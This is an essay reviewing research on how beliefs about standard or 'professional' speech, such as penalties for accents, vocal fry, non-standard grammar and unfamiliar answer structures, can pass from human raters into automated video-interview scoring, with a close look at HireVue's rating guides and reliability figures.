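# How beliefs about "professional" speech enter automated video-interview scoring

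## Language ideology and automated interview scoring

In an automated video interview, a job applicant records answers without a human interviewer, and a software model scores them. Employers use these interviews to screen more applicants than their recruiters could meet. A common worry is that the software might make more mistakes about some groups than about others. Markl and McNulty (2022), researchers at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Language technology practitioners as language managers* that a scorer could be equally accurate for all groups and still encode beliefs about what professional speech sounds like.

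Predictive bias is a systematic difference between groups in how accurately a model predicts. Markl and McNulty allow that HireVue, a company that sells automated interviews, may show none. But they argue that a model trained on interviews with applicants who got the job would learn to reward whatever the interviewers expected a professional to sound like. Their two examples of such expectations are that "vocal fry", a low creak in the voice, is bad, and that long sentences are articulate and therefore good.

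Software would apply those two rules to every applicant alike, and Markl and McNulty concede that this can look fairer than leaving the prejudice to individual interviewers. But they argue that applicants from privileged backgrounds are much more likely to have been taught how to talk in an interview and which habits to drop. They also cite an audit report on HireVue's system, according to which applicants from minority backgrounds were more likely to give very short answers. Unlike a human interviewer, who can ask for more, the system asked no follow-up questions.

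Markl and McNulty note that listeners hold creaky voice against young English-speaking women more than against men, so the human prejudice is at least partly about young women. A scoring rule that deducts points for creak in any speaker treats men and women the same, but this doesn't make creak a better guide to anyone's work. Women still lose the points they would have lost with a human interviewer, and men lose points that a human interviewer might have let them keep.

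The two equations are illustrations, though. Markl and McNulty describe a way beliefs could enter a score, and an ordinary bias test, which compares groups, could miss it. They did not inspect HireVue's model to see whether it uses creaky voice. We would need other evidence to know whether the beliefs do enter the score and how much they change it.

### Varieties and standards

Linguists call any distinguishable way of speaking a language variety. The term covers languages, dialects and accents, so English and Scottish English are both varieties. Using it avoids having to decide where a dialect stops and a language begins. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) notes that people make that distinction mostly on social and political grounds. It gives the example of Chinese "dialects", whose speakers often cannot understand each other, and of Swedish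 and Norwegian, which are officially different languages but whose speakers generally can. Everyone has an accent, including newsreaders, because an accent is the particular set of sounds a person uses (Barrett, Cramer and McGowan, *Things linguists know about language*, 2023).

A standard variety is the one that schools, dictionaries and other institutions treat as correct. It is fairly easy to define for writing but hard to define for speech. In *The standard language myth*, the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green (1997) examined how dictionaries define it. Merriam-Webster's 1993 Collegiate Dictionary defined standard English by the usage of "the educated" without saying who they were. Its pronunciation editor listened to talk shows, interviews, news and weather reports, and the preface named politicians, professors, doctors and preachers among the people whose speech counted. The editors promised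 to include every pronunciation that educated speakers use. Yet Lippi-Green found few entries with three or more pronunciations, and concluded that the editors must have had a very narrow idea of who is educated.

Education does not seem to be enough to make someone a speaker of standard English. The novelist Flannery O'Connor came from Georgia, and her teachers on the graduate writing programme at Iowa told stories for years about how impossible her speech was to understand. Few Americans of her century wrote English better, but by the usual reckoning she did not speak the standard, because of where she came from. Lippi-Green reports a study in which the linguist Dennis Preston asked 76 young white college students from southern Indiana to rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington DC by how correct the English is there. They put their own part of the country among the best. Mississippi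 came last, and they agreed more closely on its rank than on any other state's.

Milroy (2007) distinguishes the process of standardising a language from the choice of which variant becomes standard. Standardisation requires only that people accept one variant and drop its rivals, so any variant would do. Which one they accept depends on factors outside the process. Print eventually becomes almost uniform, but speech never does, so a scorer that rewards "standard" speech is rewarding closeness to something that nobody has fully described.

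### Language ideology

A language ideology is a shared belief about the value of different ways of speaking and what they reveal about speakers. One example is "American English sounds professional and competent", from the list of common beliefs that opens Piller's (2015) encyclopedia entry, *Language Ideologies*. The term goes back to a 1979 essay by the anthropologist Michael Silverstein, who defined linguistic ideologies as "sets of beliefs about language" that its users articulate "as a rationalization or justification of perceived language structure and use". On this definition, people who notice that lawyers and farmhands talk differently use such beliefs to explain why they should.

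Silverstein's word "articulate" complicates the claim about interview software. Irvine (2022), in *Revisiting Theory and Method in Language Ideology Research*, sets his definition beside an earlier one by Shirley Heath, who defined language ideology as ideas so self-evident to a group that its members need not state them. A scoring model holds no beliefs and states none. If an ideology must be stated, the model can carry one only where somebody wrote it down, for instance in the instructions to the people who rated the interviews. If an ideology can also be an unstated assumption, it can pass from the raters' scores into the model without anyone having written "creak is bad." Markl and McNulty's claim seems to depend on Heath's wider definition.

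Irvine also thinks it is a mistake to assume, as the word "ideology" suggests, that the belief is false. She prefers to call an ideology partial, meaning both that it leaves things out and that it comes from someone with a position and interests. She draws on the critic Terry Eagleton's point that nobody could survive on an entirely false view of the world. So showing that a preference for certain speech is a language ideology does not show that the preference is wrong about the job. For example, the belief that customers need to follow what a salesperson says might be both self-serving and true.

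Irvine and her colleague Susan Gal developed an account of how a way of speaking comes to stand for a kind of person, which Irvine illustrates from her own life. At seventeen she left Maryland for an elite university in Massachusetts, where new acquaintances told her she sounded southern and seemed to find it funny. She took them to mean that she sounded stupid, and she tried to speak faster, especially on the vowels. Looking back, she finds two steps in the reasoning, first that southern speech is slow and then that slow speech implies a slow mind. She has no evidence that people in Maryland actually talked more slowly than people in New England.

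In the first step, speech works as what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called an index, a sign that points to something, in this case where a speaker comes from. In the second, it works as an icon, a sign that resembles what it stands for, so slow speech is supposed to resemble slow thinking. Irvine and Gal first called this shift from index to icon "iconization". They later renamed it "rhematization" because listeners need only take the sign for a likeness, whether or not it is one. Long sentences fit the pattern fairly well, although Markl and McNulty do not spell this out. They may point to years of schooling, and a listener can then take them to resemble an orderly mind.

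The belief that matters most for hiring is standard language ideology. Lippi-Green (2004), in *Language ideology and language prejudice*, defines it as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language", which schools, the media and the courts promote. According to Piller, many Americans believe that Standard American English is the only appropriate medium for employment, though nothing in its structure makes it uniquely suited to work. When a speaker of another variety fails to get work, people may blame the laziness, low intelligence or bad attitude they infer from the speech, rather than the speech itself. The exclusion then seems fair, even to many of those excluded. Researchers have since applied the argument to large language models, the software behind chatbots. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, argue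 that these systems use standard American English as the default and so give it more authority. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, makes a similar argument about training data and feedback from human annotators.

### A stigmatised form and its grammar

Irvine and Gal also use the term "erasure" for the way an ideology hides whatever does not fit it. Smith and colleagues give the example of people who call African American English "broken English" and so ignore its consistent and complex grammar.

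Speakers of African American English, a variety that many Black Americans use, can say "Sue be singing" to mean that Sue usually sings. The *Survey chapter* on African American English in an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages explains that this "be" marks a habit. For what Sue is doing right now, the same speakers say "Sue singing" or "Sue is singing". They use the verb to mark a difference that standard English often leaves to an adverb such as "usually". Someone who knows only standard English is likely to hear "Sue be singing" as a botched "Sue is singing".

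The rule limits what speakers can say in ways that careless speech would not. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical and means that the pools are usually there. The singular "that baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is ungrammatical because a single pool stays in one place, so being there is not a recurring event. Speakers form the negative with "don't", as in "Sue don't be singing", and can form a question by putting "do" at the front, but they cannot move "be" there. An applicant who told an interviewer "I be checking the orders before they go out" would be describing a routine, which may well be what the interviewer asked about. A listener who heard only bad grammar would miss that the applicant does this regularly.

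Examples like this are one reason why linguists hold that no variety is inherently better than another. The Linguistic Society of America's resolution calls African American English "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". Another reason is that the marks of good speech are arbitrary. Barrett, Cramer and McGowan note that a good British accent requires pronouncing the "h" at the start of a word, while a good French accent requires leaving it silent. They add that every language can express complex and abstract thought, and that a missing word is a trivial problem. A language academy in Guatemala, for example, gave K'iche' Maya a word for helicopter by joining "metal" and "bird". These points concern what a variety can express, and linguists do not claim that every way of speaking serves every task equally well. Effective communication depends on who is listening and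 what they expect, which is why some preachers move out of standard English to reach a congregation, and why "Ain't No Mountain High Enough" is a better song title than a formal version would be. The resolution also says that Americans benefit from acquiring Standard English and should have the means to do so. And within any variety, some people explain things better than others. An employer can reasonably care whether an applicant will communicate well with the people the job involves, but a score can easily confuse that with how educated the applicant sounds.

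### From question to score

Automated interview systems differ a good deal, but the basic process has five steps.

1. The employer sets a question, usually to bring out a job-related quality such as problem solving.
2. The applicant records an answer, either alone in front of a camera or in conversation with an AI interviewer.
3. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a written transcript.
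4. Other software measures features of the answer, such as which words occur in it or how fast the applicant spoke.
5. A model combines the features into a score, using patterns it learned from earlier applicants whom people had rated or whose results on the job were known.

Human judgement of speech enters automated scoring before the interview, through the ratings used to build the model, and can also enter through the choice of what to measure. Markl and McNulty, drawing on earlier research, reported in 2022 that HireVue claimed to use voice data, including voice quality and choice of words, to screen and rank applicants. HireVue and its competitors also offered to adapt the training data for each client company, so an outsider who wants to know what a vendor's scoring rewards may have to examine many models.

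By late 2026, AI interviews had become ordinary in hiring. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a poll by Greenhouse, a hiring software company, of 1,347 people who recruit or hire for employers in five countries, including the United States, Germany and Australia. In the poll, 52% said their organisations already used structured AI interviews, and 73% said they either used them or planned to start within a year. Greenhouse has an interest in the trend, and a "structured AI interview" need not produce an automatic score, so the share of employers who score speech by machine may well be lower. Employers do seem to be under pressure to adopt these interviews, because applicants now use AI to send out applications in bulk, and Greenhouse found that 97% of applications never lead to a conversation.

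Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter review the AI's scores before advancing or rejecting a candidate. This should catch some errors, but it may not catch the problem Markl and McNulty describe, because the recruiter may hold much the same beliefs about professional speech as the people whose judgements trained the model.

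## How people judge speech in job interviews

Recruiters judge applicants by how they speak, and they need very little speech to do it. In 2019 Michael Kraus and colleagues at Yale University published five studies of how well Americans can tell a stranger's social class from their speech. Scientific American's *Americans Are Fast to Judge Social Class* reports that in the first, 229 people heard 27 speakers say seven words each and guessed which of them had been to college. They were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance. In another, 302 people either heard or read 90 seconds of someone talking about themselves, and placed the speaker on a ten-rung ladder of income, education and occupation. The listeners were more accurate than the readers, so some of the information must have been in the pronunciation. According to the World Economic Forum's *It's time we talked about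 social status bias in job interviews* (2019), the team also found that people whose speech was closer to the voices of Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant tended to come from a higher class, and that listeners placed them there.

In the fifth study, twenty applicants for a laboratory manager job answered the question "How would you describe yourself?" before their formal interview. The researchers gave either the audio or a transcript of the answers to 274 people with hiring experience, who had no access to résumés or the interview itself. These judges thought the higher-class candidates were more competent and a better fit for the job, and assigned them higher starting salaries and signing bonuses.

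The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in an ordinary interview. The team picked the 20 candidates from a pool of 110 because they were the furthest apart in social class, and most shortlists are less varied. The judges also had almost no other information about the candidates. Nobody measured how well the candidates would have run a laboratory, so we don't know how many of the judgements were wrong. The experiment does show that people with hiring experience will suggest a salary for someone after a few sentences on no particular topic.

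### Accents and hiring decisions

There is much more research on accents than on class. In most accent studies, listeners rate candidates who give equivalent answers in different accents. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies, found almost the same preference for candidates with a standard accent. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined 27 studies with 4,576 participants and found a Cohen's d of 0.47. *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) found 0.46. The two probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

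Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Suppose an employer advances everyone who reaches a rating that half of the standard-accented candidates reach. If the ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.46 means that about 32% of candidates with other accents would advance. An effect that psychologists would call small to medium could therefore exclude about a third of the candidates in that group who would have advanced if they had given the same answers in a standard accent.

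Hiring experience doesn't seem to reduce bias against non-standard speech much. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) summarises a third meta-analysis, which covered 22 studies and found no evidence that human resources professionals were less biased than other people. Interviewers who spoke a non-standard variety were no kinder to applicants who also spoke one. This is roughly what one would expect if people believe in standard language ideology even when it works against them.

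Both of the larger meta-analyses found that accent bias is stronger against women. Jessica Spence, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that in her team's data accent affected only how listeners judged women. *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, a policy brief from the Australian National University, describes the same pattern among 153 professionals who rated 30 voices for employability. They rated women with non-Anglo accents lowest and Anglo women highest, ahead of Anglo men. But an accent can occasionally help. *Hear, hear! A review of accent discrimination at work* (Hideg, Shen and Koval, 2024) describes an experiment in Canada in which listeners found women with a Mandarin accent warmer than women with a local one, and so more hireable, though only in industries that people think of as feminine.

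Some studies find no penalty for a second-language accent. In *Beyond the resume* (Teló, Trofimovich and colleagues, 2024), 80 human resources students in Calgary and Montreal rated candidates for jobs as a nurse or a teacher. The candidates' first language was Arabic, Tagalog or English. The students rated them after reading the résumé, after hearing a self-introduction, and after each of two interview answers, some good and some poor. The three groups were rated equally on the résumé and the introduction. On the interview answers, the students rated the Arabic and Tagalog speakers above the English speakers, and the gap was widest when the answers were poor. Teló and colleagues suggest that the students knew about accent bias and were making up for it. If so, the result may apply less to tired recruiters than to students who know that someone will look at their ratings.

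### Intelligibility, effort and prestige

Intelligibility, listening effort and prestige are different things, and an employer who argues that accents matter because staff have to make themselves understood confuses them. Intelligibility is how much of what a person says the listener understands, which a researcher can check by asking the listener to write it down. Listening effort is how hard the listener has to work to understand it. Prestige is the social standing the listener attaches to that way of speaking. A listener can understand every word of an unfamiliar accent and still find it tiring, or find a working-class accent from their own town effortless and still think it sounds uneducated.

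The evidence for prestige is fairly strong. Spence and colleagues found that in studies where listeners looked down more on non-standard speakers' status, they also had a stronger preference for hiring standard speakers. How easy the candidates were to understand made no significant difference. Maindidze and colleagues found that the bias was closely related to stereotypes of incompetence but not significantly related to comprehensibility.

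The effort of understanding a speaker may still play some part. Spence and colleagues found a stronger bias for jobs that involve a lot of communication, as one would expect if listeners worried that customers would struggle to follow. Maindidze and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it. "Comprehensibility" in this research usually means how easy the listener *says* the speaker is to understand, which is closer to effort than to intelligibility. These results therefore don't show that intelligibility is irrelevant to hiring, especially since most experimenters would avoid recordings that listeners can't follow.

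The effort of understanding a speaker can also affect whether listeners believe them. Hideg and colleagues describe work by Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar, who found that people were less inclined to believe factual statements from speakers with a foreign accent because the statements took more effort to process. Telling listeners about this effect partly corrected it. Familiarity with an accent also seems to help, so an interviewer's effort to understand a candidate is a poor guide to how the candidate will get on with colleagues who hear them every day. That effort would matter more in a job made up of short calls with strangers.

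None of these experiments followed people into a job. In *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025) came closest to checking judgements against real ability. They recorded workers reading the same short paragraph about coffee, ice cream and the colour yellow, and gave them a maths test and a verbal reasoning test of 15 questions each. Then 1,472 online participants acted as employers. They saw a brief profile of each worker, guessed the worker's score on one of the tests, and said how much they would pay to hire that worker, with real money at stake. Half heard a clip that kept the worker's accent, and the rest heard the same words in a neutral American accent.

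When employers could hear a foreign accent, they guessed that workers' scores were 0.33 points lower in maths and 0.66 points lower in verbal reasoning. They also offered 3.0 cents (3.5%) less for maths and 7.2 cents (7.9%) less for verbal reasoning. Offers fell by about as much as the guesses implied, so employers seem to have acted on what they expected of the workers, rather than paying to avoid people they disliked. The maths result seems odd, because the test used hardly any English and the employers knew that.

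Taveras and colleagues conclude that the beliefs were inaccurate, because the gap barely changed when they adjusted for the workers' real scores. This inference seems to me the weakest step in the paper.

The employers' guesses were barely related to individual workers' scores, so adjusting for those scores could not have changed much, even if the employers had been right about the average gap. The 36 accented workers actually scored 0.92 points lower in maths and 0.81 lower in verbal reasoning than the 36 others. Both gaps are larger than the employers guessed, although with so few workers the maths gap could easily be due to chance.

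The stronger evidence comes from a second version of the experiment, in which employers also saw how each worker had done on five of the 15 questions. The pay gap disappeared in maths but remained in verbal reasoning, at 10.2 cents or 16%. Five questions are a noisy measure, so some reliance on accent might still be reasonable, but employers seem to have given the accent they heard in a paragraph about ice cream at least as much weight as the test results.

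Of the three, intelligibility has the best claim to matter for a job, at least one that involves talking to people, but that claim rests more on common sense than on these experiments. The evidence links prestige to what listeners think of a candidate, but not to how well the candidate works. Performance is harder to judge when customers share the prejudice. Hideg and colleagues cite a study in which Austrian consumers participated less in a service encounter when the employee had a Serbian accent. An employer could call that a difference in the employee's performance, even though the customers were the ones who behaved differently.

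### Can listeners ignore an accent?

British people have ranked accents in much the same order for fifty years, according to Queen Mary University of London. Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England, is still at the top, Birmingham is at the bottom, and the Afro-Caribbean, Indian, Liverpool and Cockney accents are not far above it. These rankings are based on people's reactions to the names of accents. The research project Accent Bias in Britain also played ten mock interview answers to over 1,000 members of the public, who rated the speakers for a job in a law firm (*Attitudes to voices*). It again found a bias against certain accents.

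The project then played the same recordings to 61 lawyers and graduate recruiters. The answers differed in quality, and 25 other legal professionals had already judged them good or poor (Linguistics Research Digest, 2020). The researchers could therefore test whether an accent stops listeners from telling a good answer from a bad one, a separate question from whether it lowers the average rating. It mostly did not. Accent Bias in Britain's *Results* reports that the lawyers rated good answers above poor ones whatever the accent, and that their ratings closely matched those of people who had only read the answers. If anything, the lawyers found speakers of Received Pronunciation slightly less likeable.

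The lowest individual ratings for good answers, however, went to speakers of Estuary English and Multicultural London English, two working-class accents from the south-east of England. The project's researchers take this as a possible sign of "pockets of negative bias".

This seems to conflict with the finding that professionals are as biased as anyone else, but the lawyers may have been less influenced by accent because they could compare the quality of the answers. In most accent experiments the answers are equivalent, so accent is the main difference between candidates. The lawyers and the students in Calgary and Montreal heard both good and bad answers, and neither group marked candidates down for their accents overall. This explanation would be encouraging for employers, since real applicants do give better and worse answers. But 61 people is a small sample, and they may have guessed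 what the study was about.

The researchers tested only whether professionals *can* ignore an accent, as they point out in The Conversation's *British people still think some accents are smarter than others*. In one survey they cite, 76% of employers admitted to discriminating by accent. An interviewer can also put a candidate off with a look or a casual remark, and the candidate may then give a worse answer, which the interviewer fairly marks down. A recorded interview removes that problem. The project also tried several kinds of training, and Accent Bias in Britain's *Training for employers* reports that the simplest, telling recruiters that accent bias exists, worked best.

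### Vocal fry

The main evidence on creaky voice, or vocal fry, comes from *Vocal Fry May Undermine the Success of Young Women in the Labor Market* (Anderson, Klofstad and colleagues, 2014). Seven young women and seven young men recorded the sentence "Thank you for considering me for this opportunity" twice, once in their normal voice and once imitating vocal fry. Each of 800 American adults heard either the women's or the men's pairs of recordings. For each pair, they chose which recording sounded more competent, educated, trustworthy and attractive, and which speaker they would hire.

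Listeners preferred the normal voice on every question, for both male and female speakers. The preference was stronger for women's voices on everything except attractiveness, but the speaker's sex explained only about 1% of the variation in the answers. The extra penalty for women that Markl and McNulty mention was therefore present, but small compared with the overall preference for the normal voice. Female listeners judged more harshly than male listeners. The 261 listeners who had hired or fired people answered much like the rest. Willingness to hire was most closely related to trustworthiness, followed by competence, which had a much weaker link.

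The design makes the effect look larger than it would be in an interview. Listeners heard the same person say the same sentence in two ways and had to pick one, whereas a recruiter hears each applicant once. Anderson and colleagues say they wanted the contrast to be as noticeable as possible. The speakers were also imitating a voice they might not normally use, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that listeners may have been reacting to how unnatural it sounded. In an earlier study, 175 students heard one young woman use creaky voice, and they mostly liked it.

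Anderson and colleagues advise young American women to avoid vocal fry when looking for work. Feminist linguists, including Deborah Cameron, have objected to this kind of advice because it asks women to accommodate other people's prejudice, when the listeners ought to change. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The experiment is some evidence that an individual applicant might well do better without vocal fry, but it doesn't justify employers in starting to mark applicants down for it. An applicant who follows the advice also has less attention left for the interview questions, because she is monitoring her voice.

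### The order of an answer

An interview transcript leaves out accent and voice quality but preserves other conventions of speech. The sociolinguist Celia Roberts, who studies British job interviews, uses the term "linguistic penalty" for the disadvantage faced by applicants who do not know the unstated conventions for answering interview questions. These applicants may speak the language fluently and have the experience the job requires, but still not give the kind of answer the interviewer is listening for.

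Suppose an interviewer asks a warehouse worker to describe a problem they solved. Many interviewers expect the situation first, then what the applicant did, then the result. The applicant says: "We had two deliveries every morning, and we were a good team, everyone helped. One day a hospital was waiting for forty boxes. We checked each one against the order sheet, and they had everything by noon. The labels were wrong, you see. I saw it because I always read the sheet before I sign."

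The answer includes everything the interviewer needs: the labels were wrong, the applicant noticed because of a good habit, the team checked the boxes, and the hospital got its delivery on time. But the problem comes near the end, and the applicant's own part in it comes last, after several sentences about "we". By then, an interviewer waiting for "I" may have decided that the applicant went along with the others. A coached applicant would probably get a higher mark for the same facts by saying, "I noticed that forty boxes for a hospital had the wrong labels, so we checked each one against the order sheet and delivered them by noon."

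An employer could fairly say that the second answer is clearer, and that some jobs need people who can get to the point. A nurse handing over a patient at the end of a shift, for example, has to put the urgent thing first. But nurses learn how to do a handover, and an applicant could learn the interview format in an afternoon. A low mark for the first answer may mean only that nobody had taught the applicant how interviews work, and it is very little evidence of whether they can spot a wrong label.

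An interviewer could clear this up by asking, "And what did you do yourself?", but a recorded interview may not allow follow-up questions. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin recommend structured interviews, with set questions about the job and ratings based on the content of the answers, to reduce accent bias. That would probably help the warehouse worker if raters look for the facts anywhere in the answer, but not if they treat the expected order as part of the content. A scoring model may later be trained on their ratings.

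## Rating guides and the human scores that models copy

A scoring model is trained on examples that each pair an applicant's answer with a label, the number the model learns to reproduce. Vendors have mostly obtained labels either by training people to rate recorded answers or by asking employers which of their staff do well and using those people's interviews. The choice affects whose beliefs about speech can influence the score. Ratings reflect the beliefs of the raters and of whoever wrote their guide, while employee data reflect those of the managers who hired and appraised the staff.

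### Successful employees or trained raters

Markl and McNulty assume that HireVue's models learn from successful applicants, and HireVue once described its product in similar terms. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a paper on hiring software in the UK, the company promised to find the best candidates by comparing them with employees already doing the job. HireVue gave the example of a technical support role in which the top performers spoke slowly.

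A successful applicant only had to impress an interviewer, while a top performer went on to do well in the job. Labels based on performance could even work against a language ideology. Irvine's acquaintances took slow speech as a sign of a slow mind, but a model trained on HireVue's example would give it a higher score. However, performance data exist only for people the employer hired, so the model can't be trained on applicants whose speech put the interviewer off. The data may also be little more than a manager's opinion.

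By October 2020, HireVue's standard interviews used ratings instead. In HireVue's *IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2021), the psychologist Richard Landers describes how people first rated the videos for a quality such as composure, and a model then learned to predict their average rating. If no model could predict the ratings well enough, HireVue dropped the question. It used data on job performance and staff turnover to check the scores. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement Summary* (2022) reports more than 125,000 training ratings of more than 30,000 answers, and its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) reports about 60 raters, 99,411 ratings and 19 competencies.

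Markl and McNulty's account therefore seems to have been out of date for the standard product when they published it in February 2022. It may still have been right for some models built for particular clients. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found that 15 of 18 vendors adapted their assessments to a client's data or job requirements.

HireVue has not always made clear whether its scores are based on job performance or on human ratings. On an undated help page, it says that its assessment compares candidates with "top performers for the same position", and then that the models learned from the ratings of "trained behavioral analysts". It also advises clients to update their models with employees' performance data. A vendor could combine the two, but an applicant reading the page would not know whose judgement the score reflected.

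The change to ratings doesn't refute Markl and McNulty, but it means the relevant beliefs are those of the raters and the people who wrote their guide. HireVue has published part of that guide.

### How the raters worked

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, gives the most detailed account. Four of its five authors worked for HireVue. The paper reports 123,671 ratings, close to the company's 2022 figure, so it probably describes much the same data.

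The rating guide's developers began with 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, that they thought useful in many entry-level jobs. For each one, two psychologists drafted descriptions of weak, middling and strong behaviour, which other psychologists and a technical writer then revised. This produced a behaviourally anchored rating scale, which has examples of behaviour attached to points from 1 to 5. The adaptability scale, for example, describes how people react to a change and includes nothing about how they talk. Someone who reacts badly is a "novice" and gets 1, someone who is reluctant at first but comes to see the good side gets 3, and an "expert", who treats the change as a chance to learn, gets 5.

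The answers came from real job applicants in the United States and averaged about a minute and 45 seconds. The researchers chose questions that asked for a situation, what the applicant did and the result, and their sample question on adaptability ends with a request for all three. This should help applicants like the warehouse worker who left the problem until near the end, because they can see from the question what the rater wants to hear.

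HireVue hired 30 raters, most with little experience rating interviews. Two thirds were women, and 47% were White, 40% Asian and 13% Hispanic. That leaves no Black raters, although the researchers' software classified 17% of the applicants as Black. Liff and colleagues do not report which varieties of English the raters spoke.

The raters began with a session of up to two hours on common biases and on judging what they could observe rather than what they inferred, followed by a session of an hour or more on each competency. In a typical competency session, they rated five real answers, compared their ratings and heard an expert's view. Psychologists call this frame-of-reference training because it is meant to give all raters the same idea of what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Raters who were too lenient or too harsh received individual coaching.

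After training, the raters worked on one competency at a time. They rated each answer immediately after watching it and did not discuss it with each other. At least one man and one woman rated each answer, and the average of the ratings became the label. Each rater rated nearly 2,500 answers on average. On another undated help page, HireVue instead says that its psychologists rated answers individually and then compared notes to reach a consensus. The procedure may have changed, or the page may describe another set of ratings.

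The average inter-rater reliability was .66, and for Communication it was .63. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the variation in the averaged ratings comes from consistent differences between answers rather than from who happened to rate them. At .66, about a third of the variation depends on the raters. Answers had 2.28 raters on average, so the standard formula for shortening a test puts the reliability of a single rater at roughly 0.66 / (2.28 − 1.28 × 0.66), or .46.

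In HireVue's audit, Landers called the company's agreement figures "a bit lower than desirable". They ranged from .48 to .72 depending on the competency, compared with about .84 in earlier research on structured interviews. He added that the two sets of figures might not measure quite the same thing.

Low agreement between raters is probably less of a problem for the model than for an applicant interviewed by one person. One rater's odd opinion of one answer follows no pattern, so it has little effect on a model trained on thousands of answers. The model learns the tendencies that the raters share. If all of them marked applicants down for the same dialect feature, reliability would go up, and the model would learn that penalty more easily.

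HireVue judges its models largely by how well they reproduce the human ratings. The average correlation between model and raters was .66 in Liff and colleagues' study, .69 in HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, and .77 on the help page that describes a consensus. A higher correlation means the model matches the raters more closely, including in any errors they share.

### "Uses Proper Grammar"

Liff and colleagues define Communication as the ability to express ideas "in a clear and convincing manner". People who are good at it adapt the message to their audience and make sure that others understand them. Grammar appears in the accompanying list of six key behaviours, but not in the definition itself.

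| Listed behaviour | Being understood, or conforming to a standard? |
|---|---|
| "Delivers Clear & Concise Message" | Mostly being understood, though raters may find an answer clearer when it follows the interview format they expect. |
| "Uses Proper Grammar" | Conforming to a standard, unless "proper" only means easy to follow. |
| "Shares Information" | Being understood, since the listener needs something to understand. |
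| "Verifies Understanding" | Being understood. |
| "Engages Others" | Strictly neither, but listeners may find a prestigious way of speaking more engaging. |
| "Tailors Message to Audience" | Being understood, though an applicant who adapts to an employer will often move towards the standard variety. |

Suppose an applicant says, "We was two people short, so I done the labels myself." Nobody would misunderstand this, but it contains two mistakes by the rules of standard English. A rater who took "proper" to mean standard would have to mark it down, along with "I be checking the orders before they go out", which follows the rules of African American English. The first item on the list already covers answers too garbled to follow, so the grammar item would add very little if it were meant only to catch those, though it may have been.

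Some employers need standard grammar, for instance from employees who write to customers. That would be a reason to test the writing of applicants for those jobs. But HireVue built these models to work across many jobs and employers, including jobs in which hardly anyone writes to customers.

The grammar item may also count for more than one sixth of the rating. Raters hear the applicant's grammar in every sentence, but they have little evidence on two of the other items, because an applicant alone with a camera has nobody to engage and cannot check whether anyone has understood. The published results cannot show how much grammar mattered, because raters gave each answer a single Communication rating rather than one for each behaviour.

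Its influence may extend beyond the Communication score. Raters judged Communication on every answer, alongside the competency that the question was about. HireVue scores Communication on the whole interview but most other competencies on a single question, according to one of its help pages. In Liff and colleagues' data, the model's Communication scores had an average correlation of .74 with its scores for other competencies, but only .66 with the human ratings of Communication. The comparison is a little unfair, because human ratings are too noisy for any model to match perfectly. Still, with a correlation of .74, the Communication score can't be measuring something very separate from the other scores.

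Liff and colleagues suggest that an applicant who communicates badly gives the rater less evidence of anything else, which is surely part of the explanation. They also accept that rating two competencies at once probably made them look more alike. A rater who has just noticed "we was" might think slightly less of the applicant's problem solving. They also tuned the underlying language model on Communication ratings before using it for the other competencies, which could spread a preference about grammar to those scores too.

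By December 2025, HireVue was also using its guides without relying on raters' scores. HireVue (2025) describes a product in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, checks candidates' answers for the guides' key behaviours. If the Communication guide still lists proper grammar, the software may be checking for it directly.

### Rating a video and scoring a transcript

HireVue's raters were supposed to judge only the content of an answer, but they watched the recording, so they could hear the applicant's accent and see their face, clothes and room. The model receives only a transcript, and HireVue stresses that it does not assess tone of voice or facial expressions. The model therefore can't react to an accent directly, but the accent may already have affected the ratings it learned from.

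A text model can pick up such a bias only if the bias is related to the words applicants use. Suppose raters gave slightly lower marks to applicants with Indian accents. Some of these applicants might say they "passed out of college in 2019", which in Indian English means they graduated. The model could learn that answers with this phrase tend to get lower ratings, and then mark down anyone who used it. It is much less likely to pick up a rater's dislike of an applicant's wallpaper, because wallpaper has little to do with word choice. Liff and colleagues found only small average differences in ratings between broad ethnic groups, but they did not compare accents.

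Raters who agree with each other may still be reacting to things other than the answer. In *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019) studied 1,887 recorded answers from about 250 people in a simulated interview for an office job. The same five people rated every answer, with a reliability of .79. Two others labelled each speaker's race, age, gender, weight, attractiveness and accent, and the room behind them. The researchers gave a model these labels but nothing about what the speaker had said. When the model predicted an above-average rating, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing "above average" every time.

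The result is weaker than it looks because answers from the same people were in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. Each speaker answered up to eight questions, and nine labels can come close to identifying one person among 250, so the model may have partly learned which people gave good answers rather than what the raters liked to look at. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it on new people, and they leave cause to later work. The two labellers also agreed poorly on accent, with a score of .32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

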